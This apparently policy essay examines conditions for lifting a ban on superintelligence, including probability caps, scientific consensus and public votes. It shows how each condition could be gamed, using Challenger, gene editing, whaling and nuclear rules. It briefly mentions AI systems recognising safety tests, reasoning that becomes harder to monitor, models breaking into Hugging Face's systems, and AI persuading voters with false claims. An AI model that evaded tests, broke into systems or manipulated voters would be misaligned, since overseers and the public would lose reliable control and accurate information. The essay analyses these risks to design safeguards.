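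These reviewers were applying well-tested physics, and cosmic rays had already produced an enormous number of similar collisions. Nobody assessing a superintelligence would have either advantage. If the collider reviews alone could not support a figure of two in a billion, a developer's safety argument is unlikely to support one in a million.

### Are these numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a democratic government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that it can't explain a probability that has neither data nor a tested theory behind it. They also think a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Officials may also misunderstand the number. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as optimistic about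 AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

Their criticism of the estimates is largely right. Their policy conclusion is harder to accept, because a government that faces a request to build a superintelligence has to allow or forbid it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials behind them when they warned against the launch. A minister who approves the project without giving a number has still judged the risk to be low enough, and has made that judgement harder for others to examine.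 Once a law sets a cap of 1%, it also matters less whether an official finds an estimate of 15% reassuring, because the estimate is above the cap.

A cap can also place the burden of proof on the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who use high risk estimates to justify restrictions must defend those estimates. Under a ban with a probability cap, the developer must instead defend a low estimate. If no estimate is reliable, the developer can't show that it has met the cap, and the ban continues. Vredenburgh sees a similar benefit in asking for "survival stories", specific accounts of how humanity would survive the arrival of powerful AI, because people who are confident of survival then have to state their assumptions.

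Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this assumes the ban was justified. They hold that a state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and the belief that superintelligence is dangerous is one of them. This is a serious objection to imposing the ban but a weaker one to the condition for lifting it, because the belief that superintelligence is safe is just as controversial, and acting on it would expose everyone to the consequences of a mistake. The developer should therefore bear the burden of proof. But a legislator who accepts this and chooses a cap of one in a million should tell voters that no known method could show that a developer has met it.

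### Safety cases

A developer would probably present its evidence as a safety case, a format that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace to safety-critical industries. A safety case can combine tests, theory and expert judgement, and critics can see which step to attack because the reasoning is written out. But it also needs a standard to argue towards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to say which risks are unacceptable, and a probability cap would do that.

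OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for developers to be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. Requiring the documentation during training is valuable because a superintelligence might be dangerous before its release. But OpenAI describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk", a definition that includes no number. The company also calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi doubts that the plan would be enough, but he thinks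 that carrying it out in full would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI relies on four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent or limit the harm. If each layer failed 3% of the time and the failures were independent, all four would fail together slightly less than once in a million. Engineers can measure a 3% failure rate with a few hundred trials, so independent layers would offer a practical way to meet a strict cap. But a superintelligence that could defeat one layer would be more likely to defeat the rest, just as the inputs that broke one of Knight and Leveson's programs often broke others. If a single trick could defeat all four layers one time in a thousand,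 the risk of total failure would be at least one in a thousand, however well each layer had performed in its own tests.

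## How each condition could be gamed

An honest developer would struggle to prove that a superintelligence meets a strict limit on risk. A developer that only wants permission could more easily try to influence who judges the evidence and what they count. A government that wants its country to build superintelligence first could do the same, and could also appoint official panels, choose the date of a vote and classify test results.

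### Producing agreement among scientists

The easiest way for a government to pass the consensus test is to choose the scientists, which could work even if everyone on the panel is sincere. It could fill the panel with machine-learning researchers who have never worked on safety. Or it could declare the evidence secret and let only scientists with security clearance vote, many of whom would already work for the state or its contractors.

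The US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, used a fairer method in 1962 when he set up a committee on smoking and health. He let health organisations and the tobacco industry strike names from a list of about 150 candidates, and he left out people who had already taken a public position. In 1964 the committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and the industry had little basis for calling its members hand-picked opponents. A legislature could give supporters and opponents of a superintelligence project the same right to strike names. Excluding people who have taken a public position would be harder, because many leading AI researchers have already said publicly how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

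AI companies could use funding to shift the scientific consensus. Safety researchers need access to the newest systems, which only a few companies can give them, and many also depend on those companies for grants or salaries. If a company kept funding the researchers whose findings it liked and let the other grants run out, the field would gradually fill with people who thought its systems were safe, even if the company never asked anyone to change a result.

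A law that bars a developer's employees from voting could make the vote easier to game. Suppose 70 of 100 specialists in AI control judge a project safe, and the law requires 80%. If the developer hires 13 of the 30 who disagree, they lose their votes, and the project passes with 70 votes out of 87 although nobody has changed their mind. A company with this much at stake could easily afford thirteen salaries. To prevent this, legislators could fix the list of voters before a project applies and keep the requirement at 80 votes even if some people on the list later become ineligible.

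Resignations can also skew a survey of laboratory staff. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, any future survey of its employees lost one worried respondent, and a company that wanted its staff to appear less concerned could encourage other worried employees to leave. Pollsters should therefore include people who have left in the past few years.

### Manufacturing doubt

Preventing agreement is easier than producing it. If a law requires 80% of scientists to agree, anyone who can keep 21% of them unconvinced can block the finding.

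The tobacco industry showed how to keep a scientific question open. In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to cancer, the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, disputing the evidence and promising to pay for research. Over the following decades they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, much of it on questions other than whether cigarettes cause disease. In 1969 someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo, "Doubt is our product." A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2006 that the companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

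Doubt helped tobacco companies because cigarettes stayed on sale while the argument continued. Under the Statement, doubt would mainly help people who wanted to prolong the ban. Some would be sincere opponents of superintelligence, but others might be developers who had fallen behind and wanted time to catch up, or governments that feared another country's project.

If testers defeated its safeguards, a developer seeking permission could still do what the tobacco companies did and pay for studies that disputed the result. Some scientists who would have voted against the project might then decide that the flaw was unproven.

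Manufactured doubt is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. The clearest evidence that tobacco companies had a deliberate strategy came from their internal documents, most of which became public only in the 1990s through leaks and lawsuits. A law could shorten that delay by requiring developers to submit their internal safety research when they apply, and every expert who votes to declare who pays them.

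### Persuading the public

A developer that could write the poll question might need little or no campaigning to show public support. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, for example, each side of the debate could find a favorable headline in the answers to different questions. A government drafting a referendum question could also choose wording that favors the result it wants, unless the law had fixed the wording before any project existed.

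Advertising is legal in most countries and hard to restrict without also restricting honest argument. A single political message often has only a small effect, so a developer would have to buy many ads. Conversations with AI systems may be more persuasive than ads.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

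The AI systems did better than every group of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
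| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders. The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

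The AI systems probably had an advantage because they supplied more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human-length messages written at human speed, they made about 12 and lost their lead over debaters who had practised against them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants were barely more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

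These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A developer would therefore do best to campaign just before the vote. Much of the support it won might be gone within a year, but by then construction could be under way. Requiring a second vote a year later, before anyone starts building, would be a reasonable defence. However, a developer could keep campaigning in between, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

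A real campaign might work less well than these experiments. The participants were paid, had chosen to take part and sat through a long conversation, which most voters would not do. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes other experiments, in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting facts and evidence. Researchers disagree about whether tailoring messages to each person makes them much more persuasive.

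The developers who want permission to build superintelligence also control many of the most persuasive AI models, so a referendum could be unfair even if every side used AI. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, AI companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a company could influence opinion by slightly changing how its chatbot answers questions about superintelligence, without running a visible campaign.

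OpenAI prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. In its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company stopped tracking persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks because persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. This leaves OpenAI to police its own chatbot. Before a vote on superintelligence, outside auditors should ask every major chatbot the same questions each week and publish any changes in the answers.

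### Lowering the risk on paper

A developer could meet a probability cap by changing the calculation instead of making the system safer. For example, it could count only catastrophes that happen while its own staff are running the system. This would exclude the risk from stolen copies, which may be a large part of the total.

A developer could also split its project. A system with a 4% risk can't meet a 0.5% cap, but the developer could apply for eight successive versions that each add 0.5% and reach almost the same total. Companies already improve their models in steps, so the applications would look normal. A cap on the total risk from all systems would remove the advantage of splitting.

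The method that is easiest to disguise is for the developer to commission several risk estimates and submit only the lowest. Suppose ten honest consultants assess a project whose true risk is 1%, and their errors have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.03%, which would satisfy a cap of 0.1%, and the consultant who produced it could defend it sincerely. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the assessors itself, charging the developer for their work and publishing every estimate.

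A developer could also submit reassuring test results without knowing that its system had recognised the tests.

### What the Space Shuttle managers believed

People with a stake in a project can give very low estimates of its risk, even when lives depend on those estimates. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a shuttle was to be lost on a given flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports estimates ranging from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that if the risk were one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected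 to lose only one.

By the time NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, or about one in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been roughly one in a million if the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' estimate of one in 100 had been.

Estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail also varied with who made the estimate. NASA's managers put it at one in 100,000, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, at one in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center said one in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought one or two in 100 was reasonable. Four estimates are too few to prove that self-interest caused the differences. But Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines very well and still gave a figure at least 100 times lower than the independent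 engineer's.

Feynman thought the managers might have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed their figure and failed to communicate with their engineers. A regulator would have to reject the estimate in either case, so it would not need to find out which explanation is true.

NASA also weakened its safety rules as problems appeared. Engineers had originally certified a part for a given running time only after two samples had each lasted twice as long. When turbine blades in the engines cracked, NASA allowed similar blades to run for up to 1,375 seconds, although it had already found a crack at that point. US aviation regulators counted a cracked blade as a failure, but some people at NASA argued that only a completely broken one should count, which would have meant that no engine had ever failed. A probability cap can be weakened in the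 same way, by narrowing the event it covers. The people at NASA who argued for the narrower definition may have believed that they were only clarifying the rule.

The Challenger disaster was caused by the failure of a rubber seal in one of the Shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights. Because it had eroded one seal by only a third of the depth needed to make it fail, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage showed that the design had already failed.

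He blamed pressure to keep to the launch schedule, which led officials to change the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". The pressure continued after the first accident. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote most of one chapter of the official report on Columbia, found that a similar history of decisions by politicians, engineers and managers had led to both losses.

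Feynman found a better culture among the people who checked the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. Managers still suggested cutting back this testing because it had found so few errors. A superintelligence project would need testers like these and would have to protect their budget when they stopped finding faults.

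### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Some AI companies set their own limits before any legislature set limits for them. These were capability thresholds, so how the companies handled them is only indirect evidence about probability caps.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible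 Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for risk reports and outside review.

Many observers regarded this as a broken promise, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic changed the rule openly and did not claim to have met it, so it did not game its threshold. But the change shows that a company can drop a voluntary limit when keeping it becomes burdensome.

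The case is weaker evidence about a cap set by law. Anthropic never had to estimate a probability, so we don't know whether its estimate would have been honest. A law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, removing much of its stated reason for giving up the pledge. That reason would return if some countries stayed outside the ban, and developers would then ask legislators to relax the cap.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

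OpenAI kept its threshold, which had some effect. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but let other work continue. This may have been the first time a leading AI company had slowed one of its own models because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

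By 18 August OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown both to the threshold and to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. We therefore can't tell from the delay how much OpenAI would have done because of the threshold alone.

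OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it formally classed Astra as Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, but initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

I can't find gaming in this sequence either, and classing its own model as Critical was costly for OpenAI.

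OpenAI wanted to release Astra and also judged whether its safeguards were good enough. The evidence it published for its decision included tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, in which Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, up from 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It did not estimate the remaining probability of severe harm in either announcement, so outsiders could not compare the risk with any limit.

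The Astra case shows that a company will sometimes admit to crossing a threshold when the consequence is a short delay. Admitting to exceeding a probability cap would be harder, because the developer would lose permission to build at all.

OpenAI had also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have to announce the change, show that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Developers would probably ask for a similar exception to a legal cap on risk. Legislators should refuse, because two companies could each use the other's project to justify its own.

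### Which kind of cheating is easier to see

| Attack | Condition affected | Who could do it | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sympathetic scientists | Consensus test | Governments that appoint the panel | Let both sides strike names from a list |
| Hiring critics or driving them out | Consensus test | Developers | Fix the number of votes needed; include former staff |
| Manufacturing doubt | Consensus test | Opponents, rival developers and governments; applicants disputing a failed test | Disclosure of funding and internal research |
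| Slanting the question | Public buy-in test | Governments and pollsters | Settle the wording before any project exists |
| Persuasion by AI | Public buy-in test | Developers, governments and campaigners | Audit chatbots; hold a second vote a year later |
| Narrowing the event | Probability cap | Developers and compliant regulators | Define catastrophe in the law |
| Splitting the project | Probability cap | Developers | Cap the total risk from all systems |
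| Submitting the lowest estimate | Probability cap | Developers | Let the regulator choose assessors and publish every estimate |
| Relaxing the limit once it becomes costly | All three | Companies with voluntary limits; legislators under pressure | Put the limit in law and delay any change to it |

Cheating on a probability cap is easier to expose, because the developer has to state a number and explain how it got it. Feynman could compare NASA managers' estimate of a one in 100,000 chance of failure with the record of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed. Critics have less to check when a consensus is false, since every scientist who votes may be sincere. Anyone who reads a slanted poll question can see the slant, but persuasion by an AI is harder to expose because the voters it has persuaded may truly want the project to go ahead.

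Feynman made his comparison only after seven people had died. With superintelligence, critics would need to see the developer's estimate, and the assumptions behind it, before construction began.

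## What happened to earlier bans and limits with similar conditions

Scientists and governments have applied both kinds of condition to other activities. In 2015 an international committee asked for proof of safety and a broad consensus before anyone edited the genes of future children. In 1982 governments suspended commercial whaling and promised a scientific review by 1990. In 1986 the American nuclear regulator set numerical limits on the risk that reactors may pose to people living nearby. Neither ban has ended, and the nuclear limits have never been legally binding.

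### Heritable gene editing

Doctors already treat some diseases by editing genes in a patient's blood cells, and the patient's children don't inherit those changes. Heritable editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. In 2015 researchers in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The science academies of the United States, Britain and China responded by holding a summit in Washington that December.

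In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's twelve organisers called it irresponsible to use heritable editing on patients until the safety questions were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The Statement on Superintelligence set very similar conditions ten years later.

The organisers handled two matters better than the Statement does. They wanted agreement on each proposed use, so society could accept editing to prevent one fatal disease and refuse all other uses. They also said laboratory research on embryos should continue, as long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy. That exception addresses Dean Ball's worry that a ban on superintelligence might stop the research needed to lift it. But an edited embryo in a dish is harmless until someone implants it, and AI researchers may not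 be able to study a dangerous system without first having one.

The organisers did not say who would decide whether society had reached a consensus. They found that neither condition had been met, asked for regular reviews, and called for an international forum where scientists, patients, people with disabilities and faith leaders could debate the issue. Nobody gave the forum the power to decide when the debate was over.

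Fourteen months later, the US National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) dropped the word "consensus" and recommended permitting clinical trials under ten requirements. Most were medical. For example, doctors could edit a gene only to prevent a serious disease, only if there was no reasonable alternative, and only by changing it to a version already common in healthy people. The committee also asked for "broad ongoing participation and input" from the public. This is a much weaker condition than consensus, because people can take part in a consultation for years without changing its result.

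The committee had practical reasons. It thought people's values differed too much for everyone to agree even with its own recommendation. It also pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves clinical trials in the US, has no legal mandate to consider whether the public finds a technology immoral. So the 2015 organisers had asked for something the American regulator had no clear authority to check.

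Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher who had signed the 2015 statement, was dismayed by the new report. In *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017), she called it an "about-face" and noted that most of its authors had not signed the earlier statement. She suspected that they expected to meet the safety condition one day but saw no prospect of reaching broad societal consensus. She admitted that she had no complete answer to how anyone would recognise such a consensus. Her possible models were Quaker meetings, which can act without every member's full agreement, and communities that keep talking until opponents no longer think it worth pressing their case.

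These models come from small groups whose members know one another, and it is hard to see how eight billion people could use them. Baylis's complaint about the procedure is more persuasive. One committee set a condition, and a different committee replaced it without anyone showing that it had been met.

In November 2018, as a second summit gathered in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers condemned his weak medical justification, poor study design and lack of transparency. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Many critics said he had defied an international consensus, but Baylis (2019) found considerable equivocation in what they meant by "consensus".

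The same organisers weakened the public condition again. They wrote that heritable editing could become acceptable if scientists dealt with the risks and met several further criteria. Only one of these, "attention to societal effects", concerned the wider public. They expected public opinion, and policy with it, to differ between countries, and so in effect gave up on a single worldwide consensus. They also thought it was time to plan a route towards clinical trials.

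In 2020, an international commission called for "extensive societal dialogue" before a country decides whether to allow heritable editing (recommendations reproduced by the International Science Council). The organisers of a third summit, held in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" in the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023). They said that public debate still mattered, but they did not include public agreement in their list of minimum conditions.

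| Year | What scientists had to show | What was required of society |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Safety and efficacy questions resolved | Broad societal consensus on the proposed use |
| 2017 | Credible data on risks and benefits | Broad ongoing public participation and input |
| 2018 | Risks addressed | Attention to societal effects |
| 2020 | Reliable, precise edits without unwanted changes | Extensive societal dialogue before a country decides |
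| 2023 | Reasonable standards of safety and efficacy | Legal approval and responsible governance |

The scientific condition changed little in eight years, but the public condition weakened from requiring agreement to requiring consultation, and then to requiring only compliance with ordinary law. Each group of experts knew how to work towards proof of safety but not towards a consensus, so they kept the condition they could use. There is no sign that they conspired to weaken the other one.

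Heritable editing is still banned in most places, mainly because of laws that do not depend on the summits. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) counts 70 countries that prohibit it. In the US, Congress has used a clause in its budget legislation since late 2015 to forbid the FDA from considering any application for a trial. The clause treats an application as if the agency had never received it. It sets no condition for lifting the ban, and the 2017 committee complained that it blocked trials whether or not anyone met the committee's requirements. Congress could end the ban without consulting geneticists by leaving the clause out of a budget.

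In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies asked for a fixed ten-year moratorium instead, according to Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). One of their spokesmen, Bruce Levine, said that the tools to make heritable editing safe would not exist for "at least the next 10 years". The organisations did not say what should happen in 2035 if the tools existed but society was still divided. They also fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage the ordinary gene therapies their members develop. This interest is a reason to want other judges as well, though it doesn't make their warning wrong.

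ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) explains that the three organisations repeated their call that November after reports of companies trying to normalise heritable editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups with such ambitions, Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics.

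Tie hopes to collect enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift its ban, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). She argues that if the technology can be proved safe and could help hundreds of millions of people, it would be unethical not to pursue it. By that argument, proof of safety is enough, without separate public consent. The technology is also improving. Hunt describes new studies in which researchers changed single letters of DNA in human embryos with unprecedented precision, though serious obstacles remain. Amander Clark, a biologist in Los Angeles who had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier, said the work made medical use possible again.

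Developers of superintelligence could campaign in the same way: present safety data, introduce legislators to people who might benefit, and expect the public's agreement to follow. At Tie's suggestion, NPR's reporters met one sympathetic couple who had invested in her company.

### Commercial whaling

Whaling raises a different possibility, that a ban stays in place even after scientists do their part. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of governments, sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1986 season. They promised to keep this decision under review "based upon the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effect on whale populations and consider other limits.

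The treaty requires a three-quarters majority to change a catch limit. The moratorium needed that majority to pass and would need it again to be lifted, so a little over a quarter of the votes is enough to keep it in place.

According to IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, governments voted for the moratorium on commercial whaling both because scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers to agree on safe limits and because members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The text they adopted dealt only with the science. *The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment* argues from documents of the time that members intended a temporary measure, which campaigners later misrepresented as a permanent ban. But the text committed governments only to review the moratorium and consider changes, so a government that thought killing whales was wrong could vote for it without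 promising to lift it.

The IWC's Scientific Committee then spent years on the problem it had been given, and produced the Revised Management Procedure. This is a rule for calculating how many whales of one population people may kill. It needs only two kinds of data, the record of past catches and estimates of current numbers from sighting surveys. From these it estimates the present population P, the fraction D of its original size that remains, and the rate μ at which it can grow. The catch limit is

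L = 3μ × (D − 0.54) × P, if D is above 0.54, and zero otherwise

The figure of 0.54 is the protection level, which means nobody may hunt a population that is at or below 54% of its size before whaling. Suppose 50,000 whales remain, which is 74% of the original number, and μ is 2%. The limit is then 3 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 50,000, or 600 whales a year. If the population were at 60%, the limit would be only 3.6 whales a year for every thousand remaining.

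Scientists never know P, D or μ exactly, so the procedure calculates the limit for many combinations of values, gives more weight to those that fit the data better, and sets the final limit slightly below the middle of the range. Poor data therefore tend to lower the limit. If about eight years pass without a new survey, the limit starts to shrink towards zero. The committee tested the procedure in hundred-year simulations of whale populations, including cases in which the surveys were biased or whalers had under-reported their catches.

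This rule is excellent because the people who want to hunt must collect the evidence, permission expires when the evidence gets old, and two honest officials with the same data would calculate the same limit.

The Scientific Committee's procedure did not end the whaling moratorium. At the International Whaling Commission's 1992 meeting, Australia, Finland, Germany, Switzerland and the United States proposed a compromise resolution, and only Norway, which wanted whaling to resume at once, voted against it (Los Angeles Times, 1992). In 1993 the commission declined to adopt the finished procedure. Philip Hammond, the British biologist who chaired the Scientific Committee, resigned in protest at the treatment of its unanimous advice.

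In 1994 the members accepted the procedure. Animal People's *Whales for missiles*, a newspaper report from the time, estimated that the moratorium might end within a year. However, the members had decided not to use the procedure until they also agreed on a wider scheme of inspection and enforcement. They argued for more than a decade about observers, costs and penalties, and the talks broke down in 2006. Another attempt at compromise failed in 2010.

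Whaling countries saw the extra scheme as a way to keep the ban by changing the conditions for lifting it, and for some members it probably was. But there was a good reason to insist on inspectors. In the early 1990s, Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had secretly killed well over 100,000 whales and reported false figures to the IWC. A formula that relies on catch records gives unreliable results if those records are false. A legislature that wanted inspections before lifting a ban on superintelligence could avoid the same suspicion by including them in the condition from the start.

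After losing the argument over the moratorium, Norway and Iceland resumed commercial whaling without the IWC's permission. Norway did so in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, according to Reuters' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). Norway could do so legally because it had formally objected to the moratorium. It calculates its own quotas with what looks like the IWC's scientific rule, but it has loosened one setting, which allows it to catch more whales. The IWC's version is set to leave a typical population at about 72% of its original size after a century, and Norway's at about 60%.

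Japan used an exemption in the 1946 treaty that allows governments to kill whales for scientific research. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1992 that Japan was killing about 300 a year this way, and Animal People noted that both Japan and Norway sold the meat. If a ban on superintelligence exempted research, a company could likewise build a system for "study" and then sell access to it.

In 2018 a majority of International Whaling Commission (IWC) members adopted a declaration that the organisation's purpose was to conserve whales in perpetuity. By then, most members supported the moratorium on commercial whaling for reasons that had little to do with scientific uncertainty, its official justification. Japan announced its withdrawal that December, left in 2019, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

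Supporters of whaling are still trying to revive the commercial hunt. At the IWC's 2026 meeting, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution to do so, but it was dropped on the last day (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). The country has never hunted whales commercially. *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, a press release from the campaign group OceanCare, reports that the country's commissioner was asked in 2024 about a possible bargain with Japan. He pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese aid over two decades and asked, "Is that wrong?" The release also cites a poll commissioned by a local conservation trust, in which 64% of the country's people opposed commercial whaling and 68% did not know that their government supported it.

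If many countries had to approve a superintelligence project, a wealthy developer or its government could try to buy votes from small countries in the same way. Having each government consent for its country would not prevent this, because a government can vote against its people's wishes without the public noticing.

Scientists produced the rule the IWC had asked for, but the ban continued because many members objected to whaling itself. People who care about whales may welcome that outcome, since commercial whaling is now rare and Iceland's government plans to propose a permanent ban in February 2027. But a country negotiating over superintelligence may refuse to join a ban because it doubts any promise to lift it when scientists are satisfied. If governments have moral objections as well as scientific ones, they should state both in the condition.

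### US nuclear safety goals

American nuclear law combines a condition stated in words with a set of numbers. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set goals for reactor safety. The NRC tried out a first version from 1983 and adopted the final one in 1986, according to a later NRC history.

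The NRC first stated two goals in words. People living near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways to generate electricity. It then set two numerical objectives to define "significant", according to one of its policy papers. For an average person near a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying from all other accidents. For the population of the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

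About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the first objective came to roughly one in two million a year. The second came to about one in 500,000. The regulator chose 0.1% as a number that most people would regard as small compared with the risks they already live with, and did not calculate it. Many companies had asked for 1%.

Engineers estimate risks this small by listing the ways an accident could unfold, such as a pump failing while a backup generator is out of service, and combining the failure rates of the parts. In practice the regulator mostly uses a simpler target, that the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core should be below about one in 10,000 a year. This target applies to each reactor, and the US has about 95, so if every one just met it, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be roughly 1% a year.

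The regulator compares the mean estimate of the plant's risk with the objective. A small chance that the risk is very high raises that mean, but the regulator doesn't require any particular level of confidence that the true risk is below the objective.

None of these numbers is law. The NRC calls its policy statement "not a regulation". Under the binding test, which Congress wrote, the regulator must have reasonable assurance that public health and safety are "adequately protected", a phrase from the NRC's description of its mission. No statute or regulation gives a probability at which protection becomes adequate.

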